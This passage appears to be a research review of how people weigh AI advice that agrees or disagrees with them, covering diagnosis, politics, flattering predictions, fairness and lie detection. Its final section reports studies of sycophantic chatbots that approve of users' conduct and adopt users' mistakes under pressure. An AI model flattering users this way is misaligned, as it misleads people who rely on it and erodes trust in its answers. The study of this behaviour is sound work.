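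Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases after the AI contradicted it and in 1.2% after the AI confirmed it. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after confirmation and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They also took longer to decide after a contradiction. Giving the recommendation in a human-like rather than a machine-like voice made no detectable difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see these results as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief. They accept that the difference in switching does not show this by itself, since people who deferred to the AI would also switch only when it contradicted them. They argue mainly that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence when the AI contradicted her as she gained when it agreed with her.

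That is not true when people can change their answer, because they then report their confidence in the new one. Suppose a participant thinks diagnosis A is 60% likely to be right and B and C are each 20% likely. She believes the AI is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong answers. If it recommends A, her confidence should rise to about 88%. If it recommends B, she should switch to B and be about 54% confident. Even without bias, her stated confidence would rise by 28 points after agreement and fall by only 6 after disagreement.

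The average fall of 0.09 in the experiment combines two such groups. People who switched were slightly more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, by 0.24 points, while people who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points. The second group looks more biased, but a participant who starts out 80% sure of A, with 10% each for B and C, should keep A after the AI recommends B, with her confidence falling to about 59%. If the AI recommends A, her confidence should rise only to about 95%, so contradiction should lower her confidence more than confirmation raises it.

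Even this comparison has a problem, because the participants who thought most highly of the AI had probably switched when it contradicted them. Those who kept their diagnosis were likely to be the ones who trusted it least, and people who think a system is unreliable have little reason to lose confidence when it disagrees with them. The confirmed cases, by contrast, include nearly everyone. To separate the explanations, the researchers would have needed to ask participants, before the AI gave any advice, how accurate they thought it was.

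The increase in confidence after confirmation may be dangerous in practice, whether or not it is a bias. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which pathologists misjudged how much of a tissue sample was tumour, and an AI system reinforced the mistake by repeating their estimate. Someone who wrongly thinks her chest pain is indigestion could similarly put off seeing a doctor after a symptom checker agrees with her.

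It is unclear how often this would happen. The researchers were not medical professionals and did not assess which diagnoses were correct, so the experiment cannot distinguish overreliance from sensible changes of mind. Participants were also judging someone else's symptoms, whereas people assessing their own may have strong hopes about the answer as well as beliefs.

### Political views and opposing advice

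In politics, people may form an opinion of an AI adviser before they know what it will recommend. Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, report that liberals accept AI in policy-making more, and think it more impartial, when the policy leans conservative, while conservatives are more favourable when it leans liberal. The researchers conclude that people welcome AI where it might disrupt policies they oppose and resist it where it might disrupt policies they support.

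A liberal who dislikes a policy has good reason to welcome an adviser that might recommend changing it, but that doesn't give her reason to think the adviser is impartial. She might infer its impartiality from a prior belief that the policy results from bias, since an impartial adviser would probably reject such a policy. That inference should apply equally to a human adviser, but Cornil and colleagues report that the pattern seems specific to AI. This gives some support to their explanation, motivated reasoning, although people could also believe that AI is more likely than a human expert to break with existing policy.

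People often change their minds when an AI system disagrees with them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 American adults to judge 12 factual claims and 12 controversial opinions each. Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, excluding the midpoint, then read an AI response and marked their view again. The AI was always right on factual claims, though participants didn't know this. On opinions, it supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half.

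In 21.0% of all responses, participants switched to the AI's side. The AI had disagreed with them in only about 43% of cases, so they switched in roughly half of the cases where they could. This is close to the 45.7% that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found with medical cases. In another 9.0% of all responses, participants kept their position but became less sure of it.

| Type of statement | On the AI's side before its response | On the AI's side afterwards |
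|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Opinions | 50.0% | 65.2% |

On factual claims, the AI argued for the correct side, so its advice made participants considerably more accurate. They changed sides less often on opinions, and less often when they started with a strong view. Both patterns are reasonable, since an opinion may rest on values that the AI's arguments do not address, and a person who is nearly certain needs more evidence to change her mind. More participants changed sides when the AI's responses contained more facts, statistics and sources, which suggests that they weighed the content as well as checking whether it matched their views.

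Some apparent resistance to the AI's advice came from misunderstanding it. In 19.3% of responses, participants moved away from the AI's position, sometimes when it had agreed with them. But in about one case in ten, they had misread which side the AI was on. When Wu and colleagues measured movement against the side participants thought the AI had taken, the share moving away fell to 12.2%.

The participants may have been more open to persuasion than most people. About 94% reported at least moderate trust in AI, and participants could earn a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims. Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who judged fewer than half of those claims correctly, some of whom may have kept rejecting the AI's correct answers.

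These results count against the idea that people dismiss advice that contradicts their beliefs, but they don't show whether people find such advice less credible. Wu and colleagues measured only how participants' beliefs changed. To find out whether participants' opinion of the AI fell more than it should have, they would have needed to ask how accurate participants thought it was before and after each response.

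## Predictions people hope for and predictions they fear

People often have hopes and fears about what an AI adviser will tell them, as well as beliefs about what is true. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft (2024) tested how people respond to good and bad forecasts about themselves. They gave 238 people invented predictions about their future as investors.

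### An investment game with invented predictions

Participants entered the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game. They started with $10,000 in virtual money and divided it among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds, each representing a year. The researchers told them that better results would increase their pay. The researchers had fixed the sequence of good and bad markets in advance, and the "customised" portfolio that the game recommended was the same for everyone.

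Each participant then read three predictions in random order, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality and one on an AI model's analysis. For 119 people, chosen at random, all three predictions were positive and described them as rational investors who controlled their emotions and would earn above-average returns. The other 119 read that they were impulsive, let their emotions sway them and would earn below-average returns.

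Participants rated each prediction on a seven-point scale for validity, reliability, usefulness and personalisation, with two statements for each. The validity statements were "I find the prediction convincing" and "The prediction is accurate". The reliability statements were about trust in the source. People who received negative predictions rated them 1.19 points lower for validity than people who received positive predictions rated theirs (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53).

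The gap between good and bad news was about the same for all three sources. Participants did distinguish between the sources, rating astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI's. The estimates are consistent with the gap differing between AI and astrology by up to about 0.4 points, so most of the effect is not specific to AI.

*Personal Validation Effect in LLMs* (Pataranutaporn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a companion analysis presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, uses the same 238 people, so it is not an independent replication of the first result. The personal validation effect, which the psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated in 1949, is people's tendency to accept a vague, general description as an accurate picture of themselves. An earlier version of the analysis in Lee's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), gives these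 averages for the three sources combined, along with the estimated percentage gains for the AI's predictions.

| Quality rated | Positive predictions | Negative predictions | Estimated gain for positive AI predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 36% |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 42% |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 27% |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 22% |

The 36% comes from a statistical model that estimates average validity ratings of 5.20 for a positive AI prediction and 3.83 for a negative one, after adjusting for differences between participants. Percentages like this depend on how the researchers number the scale. If it had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have produced a gain of 48%. The average validity ratings in the table differ by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect however the scale is numbered. Nobody received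 a neutral prediction, so the experiment can't show how much good news raised the ratings and how much bad news lowered them.

### Astrology and analytic thinking

People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. With other characteristics held constant, each extra point a participant gave the astrological prediction was associated with 0.31 more points for the AI's, and each extra point for the personality prediction was associated with 0.46 more. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that people approach AI predictions less rationally than popular accounts suggest.

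But the three predictions made nearly identical claims. In the examples the researchers published, the opening lines differ, but the descriptions of the participant's rationality, emotions and future returns are almost word for word the same. Someone who recognised herself in one had good reason to agree with all three. The researchers also don't list whether the predictions were positive or negative among their control variables for this analysis, and that difference alone would make the three ratings rise and fall together.

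A separate questionnaire about paranormal beliefs avoids the problem of shared wording. Its items included whether black cats bring bad luck and whether the soul survives death. Participants who scored one standard deviation above average on it rated the AI's prediction about 0.4 points more valid. This is better evidence of a link with superstition, but on both questionnaires agreeing with any item raised the score, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both.

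Lee and colleagues had expected analytic thinkers to find AI more credible than astrology. They measured cognitive style by asking people how much they enjoy hard thinking and by giving them puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. One puzzle asked what place a runner is in after passing the person in second (the answer is second). The researchers found no clear relationship between cognitive style and belief in any of the predictions. For the invented AI prediction, the estimate ranges from essentially no difference to a rating 0.37 points higher for someone one standard deviation more analytic, so analytic people may have believed it slightly more.

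*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* also concludes that whether the news was good or bad had less effect on how reliable analytic people found the source. The thesis's coefficients do not support this. They imply that the gap in reliability ratings between good and bad news grew with analytic score, though by a negligible amount (about 0.05 points for each point of analytic score).

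### Optimistic beliefs about oneself

The thesis attributes the preference for positive predictions to people's "hopes and self-perceptions". These are different explanations, and the experiment cannot separate them because nobody asked participants beforehand how rational they thought they were. A woman who believes that she handles money sensibly should rate a description of her as inaccurate if it calls her impulsive, whatever she would like to be true, because she has years of experience to go on and the AI system has data from only one game.

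Bayes's rule shows how large a gap such a belief could reasonably produce. Suppose she is 70% sure she is a rational investor. As in the earlier examples, she thinks the source is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time).

| Prediction received | Chance that the prediction is true | Chance that the source is good |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 57% |
| Negative | 50% | 40% |

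She should find the positive prediction much more believable, even if she has no wish to be rational. The kind of prediction should also affect her opinion of the source, but only about half as much. The real ratings had a similar pattern, with gaps of 1.19 points for validity and 0.75 for reliability. This pattern fits an explanation based on belief, though wishes could also have affected the two ratings differently.

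The belief explanation holds only if participants were, on average, optimistic about themselves. Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans* that people have a positive bias about their own future. This is only weak support, because the study is a conference poster with 60 participants and doesn't concern investing.

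Wishful thinking probably contributed too, since Thaler's participants gave more credibility to good news about their own performance even though his design cancelled out the effect of their prior beliefs. But Thaler's result does not show how much of the 1.19 points came from wishful thinking, because his participants stated probabilities and Lee's gave ratings.

### Favourable decisions and fairness

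In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where a "Masters" qualification gives access to better-paid work. The workers read about a new algorithm for awarding the qualification and said whether they thought they would pass. They then submitted their worker IDs, supposedly so that the algorithm could examine their records, and received a pass or a fail that the researchers had chosen at random.

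The researchers also varied the algorithm's error rates. Some workers saw rates of about 6% for every group. Others saw a biased algorithm that was wrong about 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, with similar disparities by age and race. Everyone had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing.

Among the 579 workers analysed, those who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Those who had read about the biased algorithm rated it 0.40 points less fair than those who had read about the unbiased one. A worker's own result therefore affected ratings more than twice as much as this degree of bias against groups. The ratio might differ if the disparities were larger or the qualification less valuable. How the organisation had developed the algorithm, including how much it published about it, had no significant overall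 effect.

Workers who expected to fail found a pass fairer than a fail (p = 0.02), as did those who expected to pass. If people preferred results that matched their expectations, the workers who expected to fail should have found a fail fairer. Because these workers presumably did not want the result they expected, their judgments are better evidence for the influence of wishes than Lee and colleagues provide.

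This evidence is still not conclusive, because workers were asked what result the algorithm would give, not what they deserved. A worker with a good record who expected an unfair algorithm to fail her would feel vindicated when it did, and her low rating of it would follow from her beliefs. The pass-or-fail question also groups someone who gives herself a 45% chance of passing with someone who is sure she will fail.

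Fairness also differs from accuracy. A lottery can be fair even though it ignores merit, and an accurate algorithm can be unfair if it uses information it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues averaged the answers to six questions, most about fairness but one about whether the process would make mistakes. Their result shows that people think better of an algorithm that favours them, but it doesn't show that they would rely more on its answer to another question.

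### Bad decisions from people and machines

People seem to react less negatively to an unfavourable decision, and to think it fairer, when it comes from an AI system rather than a person. *For me or against me?* found this in a set of six experiments with 2,794 participants. The difference arose partly because people saw AI as unemotional, and it shrank when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased.

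This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who compared good and bad results from the same algorithm. Some invented fairness ratings show how both findings can be true:

| | Favourable decision | Unfavourable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a person | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Made by an AI system | 5.5 | 4.2 |

Here people think the AI is less fair when it decides against them, but still fairer than a person who does the same. Researchers who compared only good and bad news from AI would therefore find that people favour the welcome answer, while those who compared only bad news from AI and from a person would find that people favour AI.

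People could reasonably trust a machine's refusal more than a person's. An applicant rejected by a manager may wonder whether the manager disliked her, whereas a scoring system has no feelings about her. But the system can still treat people like her unfairly, for instance because it learned from a company's past hiring decisions. That may be why the reminder about bias reduced AI's advantage.

### When reassurance is hard to believe

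In medicine, people seem especially reluctant to accept good news from AI. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies by Gaczek, Pozharliev, Leszczyński and Zieliński. Compared with how they responded to a human adviser, people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation when it reported that they did not need medical care than when it reported that they might need urgent care. They found the AI's reassuring diagnosis less trustworthy, and the effect was stronger among people anxious about their health.

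The title slightly overstates what this comparison shows. The studies show that AI does worse relative to a human adviser when the news is good. As with the fairness ratings, people could still accept an AI's good news more readily than its bad news.

Even so, the result is hard to explain by wishful thinking. Wishful thinking should make people more willing to accept good news from an AI, especially if they badly want to hear it, and anxious people presumably hope to be healthy at least as much as others do. But they may also expect to be ill, so reassurance would contradict what they believe.

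Another possible explanation is that some mistakes are worse than others. If an AI wrongly sends a patient to a doctor, she loses an afternoon, but if it wrongly tells her to stay at home, a serious illness may go untreated. Suppose she considers a missed illness 100 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. She should then see a doctor whenever her chance of being ill is above about 1%, so she should go if she thinks it is 10%.

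| Adviser | Chance of illness after bad news | Chance of illness after good news |
|---|---|---|
| AI she thinks is right 90% of the time | 50% | 1.2% |
| Person she thinks is right 95% of the time | 68% | 0.6% |

She should stay at home only after good news from the person, and make an appointment after bad news from either adviser or good news from the AI. She believes both reassurances almost completely, but a small difference in accuracy changes what she does after good news. If she worried less and thought a missed illness only 50 times as bad, she would stay at home after good news from either. Greater anxiety can therefore lead someone to treat the two advisers differently, although someone anxious enough would not accept reassurance from either.

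This calculation explains a difference in behaviour better than a difference in trust, but Gaczek and colleagues found that people's lower trust in the AI's diagnosis partly explained their reluctance. Some people may call a diagnosis trustworthy only when they would feel safe acting on it, so their rating already reflects the harm a mistake could do. Others may have thought that AI is worse at recognising health than illness.

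The researchers also found that evidence that other people approved, such as the number of satisfied customers, weakened the effect of anxiety. Such evidence may make patients more comfortable, but satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy here, because a patient whom the AI has wrongly reassured can stay satisfied until her illness becomes obvious.

### Accusing someone of lying

A user who accepts a wrong answer in a medical case usually suffers for it herself, but if she accepts an AI system's wrong judgment about whether someone else is lying, that person may suffer instead. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked 373 people to judge ten written statements about experiences such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. Half the statements were lies, and each came with a possible motive, such as getting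 more money from an insurer.

Participants saw a supposed AI lie detector's verdict on a statement, on a scale from −50 (confidently judged a lie) to +50 (confidently judged true), and gave their own verdict on the same scale. Half worked with a system that was right 89% of the time and half with one that was right 54% of the time, and the researchers told them which system they had.

Participants' verdicts were on average 19.4 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's when it judged a statement to be a lie, and 5.3 points closer to "lie" when it judged a statement to be true. In both cases, their verdicts stayed closer to those of the more accurate system. But they moved further from that system's verdicts as its confidence rose, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. Loconte and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the accurate system most when it was most confident.

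On average, participants weakened the AI's confident accusations more than they reversed them, so the title's claim that people "reject" them should be read with care. The accusations averaged about −25, and a shift of 19.4 points took participants to about −6, which is still on the "lie" side.

The pattern could also arise without any special dislike of confident AI. Suppose that a participant settles halfway between the AI's score and her own opinion, and that her opinions average +14 because she thinks most people tell the truth. If the AI gives −25, her final score will be 19.5 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's. If it gives +25, her final score will be 5.5 points closer to "lie". These figures almost exactly match the results. She would end up about 10 points away from a low-confidence accusation of −5 and about 30 points away from a high-confidence one of −45, even though she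 gives the AI the same weight each time.

Participants did not judge the statements before seeing the AI's verdict, so nobody can check this explanation directly. Even so, distance from a confident verdict is a poor measure of distrust, because an extreme score leaves more room to move towards the middle, where the participant's slider also started.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to accuse because a false accusation can do harm. They did not test this by varying the consequences, and no one suffered from a wrong verdict. People would also make few accusations if they expected most statements to be honest. That expectation is reasonable in everyday life, since most people rarely lie, but it was wrong for this set of statements.

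Overconfidence also contributed. People who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies moved further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). On average, even participants with the 89% system rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, although earlier research finds that untrained people do little better than chance.

Participants' changes made the accurate system's verdicts worse. The researchers measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lie. It fell from 0.90 for the AI alone to 0.76 after participants had given their verdicts. With the inaccurate system, the change from 0.54 to 0.57 was not a significant improvement. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, wrongly reports these figures as percentages of lies detected, but rightly points out that participants had no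 financial incentive to be accurate.

A real reluctance to accuse could be sensible even though it leads to more mistakes. If an insurance investigator thinks that wrongly accusing an honest customer is three times as bad as missing a lie, she should accuse only when she is more than 75% sure. She should therefore pay a claim when she is 60% sure the customer is lying, but she has no reason to lower that estimate to 40%. When participants use a single slider both to give a verdict and to express their uncertainty, researchers cannot separate what participants believe from what they are willing to do about it.

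People may also be more willing to accuse someone when an AI's verdict makes them feel less responsible for the accusation. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people were less willing to accuse others without support from an AI. Those who had chosen to see the AI's predictions followed its accusations more often than those who saw them automatically, but they may have trusted the AI more from the start.

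### Rating advice, acting on it and avoiding it

Lee and colleagues' participants risked nothing by calling a flattering prediction accurate, since they made no further investments. The woman with the pension forecast has more to lose. If she retires on a forecast that is too optimistic, she could run out of money in her eighties, whereas by working one more year she would give up only a year of retirement. She might rate the forecast six out of seven and still not hand in her notice. A researcher could therefore judge her credulous from her rating alone but sceptical from her decision alone.

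People can also avoid looking at unwelcome advice. *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?* reports an online experiment that tested for two kinds of avoidance. Participants worked on a knapsack problem, which involves finding the most valuable combination of items within a limit. A computer's help is useful because the number of combinations grows very quickly, making such problems hard to solve by hand.

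Participants did not avoid the help when it might have suggested changing their first choice. This counts against the idea that people ignore advisers to protect their pride, at least on a puzzle where a mistake reflects little on them. It also fits earlier experiments in which people often changed their answer when an AI gave a different one.

But participants did seem to avoid information that could have tempted them to act selfishly. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that participants may have done this to commit themselves to being more generous. If so, this motive worked against their financial interest, unlike the wish for a flattering prediction or a pass.

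People can avoid advice because they fear it will tempt them, without doubting its accuracy. Someone on a diet might avoid the dessert menu because she knows it will tempt her. Similarly, a person who fears being tempted to gain at someone else's expense has most reason to avoid a system that would reliably show her how. Low use would then reflect confidence in the system, and evidence of its accuracy would not persuade her to consult it.

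## Assistants that agree with their users

Users often tell a chatbot what they already think, information that the advisers in most of these experiments did not have. The woman planning her retirement might type that she calculates her savings will last until she is 90, and ask whether that is right. A yes is evidence that she is right if the assistant does its own calculation, but not if it would have said yes to any figure she gave. An assistant that agrees automatically could still earn a good reputation after a run of such answers, as with the echoing adviser in the earlier calculation.

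### What agreement is worth

Real assistants probably fall between always repeating the user's view and always giving their own judgement. Suppose a user is 80% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and says so. The assistant's own judgement is right 90% of the time, but half the time it repeats her view instead. If yes is the right answer, it says yes 95% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9). If yes is wrong, it still says yes 55% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). Its agreement should therefore raise her confidence only from 80% to about 87%.

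| Chance that the assistant repeats her view | How often it disagrees | Her confidence after it agrees | Her confidence after it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 97% | 31% |
| 50% | 13% | 87% | 31% |
| 90% | 3% | 81% | 31% |
| 100% | never | 80% | – |

Disagreement remains fully informative because the assistant disagrees only when its answer is independent of the user's. Someone whose assistant nearly always agrees should therefore give little weight to its agreement and a lot to its disagreement. People without feedback tend to do something close to the opposite, since advisers gained influence by agreeing in the experiments by Lu and Yin and by Pescetelli and Yeung. The woman could also ask how long her savings will last without mentioning her own figure, so that the assistant has no figure to repeat.

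### How often assistants side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On requests for personal advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and they report that the models approved 48% more often. This seems to mean 48 percentage points, because their chart shows each model's difference from the human rate. They counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, a median of 885 per model out of 3,027 questions.

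The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's verdict had gone against all of these posters, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the poster that the "intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

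The 51% could come from poor judgement as well as from sycophancy, because a model that chose at random would also have sided with about half of these posters. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides clearer evidence from a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. On three sets of two-option questions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 72–80% of the time, compared with about half the time expected of a model that ignored that opinion.

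### Approval and disapproval in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how approval affects users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. This table compares participants who received approval with those who received disapproval. Participants rated how far they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or make amends, on seven-point scales.

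| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" label | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +15% | +9% |

In the first and third experiments, participants who received approval also rated the assistant 6–9% higher for trust and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The effect on amends appeared in participants' messages to the other person in the conflict as well as in their ratings. In the messages, 75% of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

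These differences do not show how flattery compares with honest advice. According to a 2025 preprint of the same study, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They set both verdicts before the user typed anything, so neither was evidence about the conflict. They left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval.

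Without a neutral version, it is unclear whether approval made people less willing to make amends or disapproval made them more willing. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a 1,099-person study of conflicts. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The study used different measures from Cheng and colleagues', but the result suggests that disapproval produced part of the gap in the table.

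Being less willing to apologise can also be justified. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the assistant heard only one side. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit readers had blamed the person.

Users don't seem to notice when an assistant's agreement is predetermined. According to the preprint, participants described the approving and disapproving assistants as objective or unbiased about equally often. People who think an opinion is impartial have no reason to discount it for bias.

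People rated the answer higher when told that a person, rather than an AI, had written it, by 0.64 points for quality and 1.09 for moral trust, which covers qualities such as integrity and goodwill. But the label did not significantly change how much the answer's approval affected their judgement of the conflict. In a study by Maier and colleagues, participants rated a chatbot above human advisers, but the chatbot had also given much fuller advice.

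### An accuracy-first assistant

Naveed and Fain used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. A second was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to change its position only for a good reason. A mildly sycophantic version was told to begin by agreeing and to raise any concerns gently. A strongly sycophantic version was told to agree even when it had doubts and to back down whenever the user objected.

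| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after pressure | Told both sides of a conflict that they were not in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53% | 81.9% | 19% |
| Default | 54% | 59.6% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 63% |

All four versions did about equally well on the general knowledge test, in which no user expressed a view, so the instructions had not changed what the model knew. The pressure test used different questions, which invite common misconceptions. After the model answered, a simulated user repeatedly argued for an incorrect or alternative answer. If a real user insisted on a mistake in this way, the strongly sycophantic version would nearly always adopt the mistake as its own answer.

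Repeated argument is an unusually tough test. When a user only questioned the answer, the versions wrongly changed it in 4–15% of cases. The default version was more easily swayed when users said how they felt about a piece of work. If a user said that she really liked a poem, argument or piece of mathematics, its feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference. The figure was 65% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one.

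Naveed and Fain randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of these assistants. Participants discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated each conversation on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 for treating their view with respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. The accuracy-first version also scored lower than the default on satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26).

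After statistical adjustment, the accuracy-first version scored significantly lower than each of the other three on respect and satisfaction, but on trust it scored significantly lower only than the default. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the default on any of the three ratings. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small benefit from making the assistant more sycophantic than the default, but the default had the highest average for both satisfaction and trust.

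The default assistant already agreed with users most of the time, so there may have been little approval left to gain. People may also find constant agreement unconvincing.

The four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, in 36–39% of discussions. Participants became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% for the default. Losing some confidence can be good when a person hears a serious objection for the first time, but it may also make the conversation less satisfying.

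In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one of them a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them using an assistant's feedback. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality, as scored by an AI grader that did not know which version each writer had used. Many people can write such emails without help, so the task may have been too easy to show a benefit from franker criticism.

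### Choosing between assistants

Each participant in Naveed and Fain's study used only one assistant and so could not compare it with the others. In one of the five main studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people discussed a personal problem with three assistants: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that questioned the user's views. Participants had three exchanges with each assistant, without knowing how the assistants differed, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, well above the one-third expected by chance.

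People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other two to say that their assistant gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Participants therefore seem to have distinguished feeling understood from being well informed. In another of the studies, 391 people rated a sycophantic assistant much higher than a neutral one for care and validation, but about the same for practical information and new perspectives.

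This distinction weakens in everyday use if people act on advice because they like the adviser. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal matters with one of the three assistants in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Participants who used the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful than participants who used the neutral one did. They also said they were more likely to act on its advice, though they were not significantly more certain of their own views. Participants only reported their intentions, and the study could not establish which advice was good.

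*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports that people sometimes prefer an adviser that disagrees with them. Its 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision. Someone who valued caring for others above achievement would have seen replies like these:

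| What the adviser shared with the user | Recommendation | Reason | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Values only | Stay at home | Friendships last better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* suggests that people may value an alternative recommendation when it appeals to what they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking which option she would take. That inference may be wrong, since a person who values her friends may still want to stay at home.

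A simpler explanation for the 40% is that participants chose advisers who agreed with them. Only one of the three advisers recommended the option that the questionnaire counted against. If participants favoured that option in 40% of cases and always chose an adviser who agreed with them, that adviser would receive 40% of the choices and the other two would share 60%, which is almost exactly what happened. The result is therefore as consistent with wanting agreement as with wanting a different view.

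The preference also weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisers would recommend. The balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their values towards the one that shared both their values and their decisions, leaving no adviser with a reliable lead. Participants refused all the advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. Hearing a recommendation one can reject is less risky than handing a decision to a system that might make the wrong one.

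### Disagreement, tone and accuracy

Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant may have received low ratings for its manner as well as for what it said. Its instructions were to push back directly, point out flaws unasked, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. It was also supposed to be respectful, but a user could still have found it brusque. Naveed and Fain accept that their study cannot separate dislike of disagreement from dislike of how the assistant expressed it.

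In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, participants read approving or disapproving answers written in either a warm, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style did not significantly change how much approval raised ratings of the answer's quality, the assistant's competence or the chance of using it again. People thus seem to rate disapproving answers lower even when the tone is warm.

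Tone did affect moral trust. Approval raised this rating by 0.61 points, apparently in the neutral style, but the warm style reduced that advantage by 0.57 points, to almost nothing. A warm assistant that criticizes may therefore seem about as honest and well-meaning as a warm one that approves. However, the reduction was only just statistically significant and could have been anywhere from nearly zero to more than a point.

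Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three assistants the same instructions about tone, and most people still chose the sycophantic one. But to create the neutral assistant, the researchers had the model rewrite its answers without validating language. This probably removed some warmth too, since it is hard to take out praise for someone's reasoning without changing the tone.

Users are not always biased when they rate an assistant lower for disagreeing with them, as the earlier calculations showed. In a personal conflict, the user also knows much that the assistant does not.

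Participants in these experiments could not see how accurate the assistants were, so none of the results shows that people dislike accuracy itself. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but collected ratings after discussions of policies that have no agreed right answer. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the disapproving assistant had been instructed to disapprove and was not necessarily right. When Jones and colleagues told students the correct answers, the students gave the highest ratings to the adviser that had always been right, even though it had contradicted answers they felt sure of.

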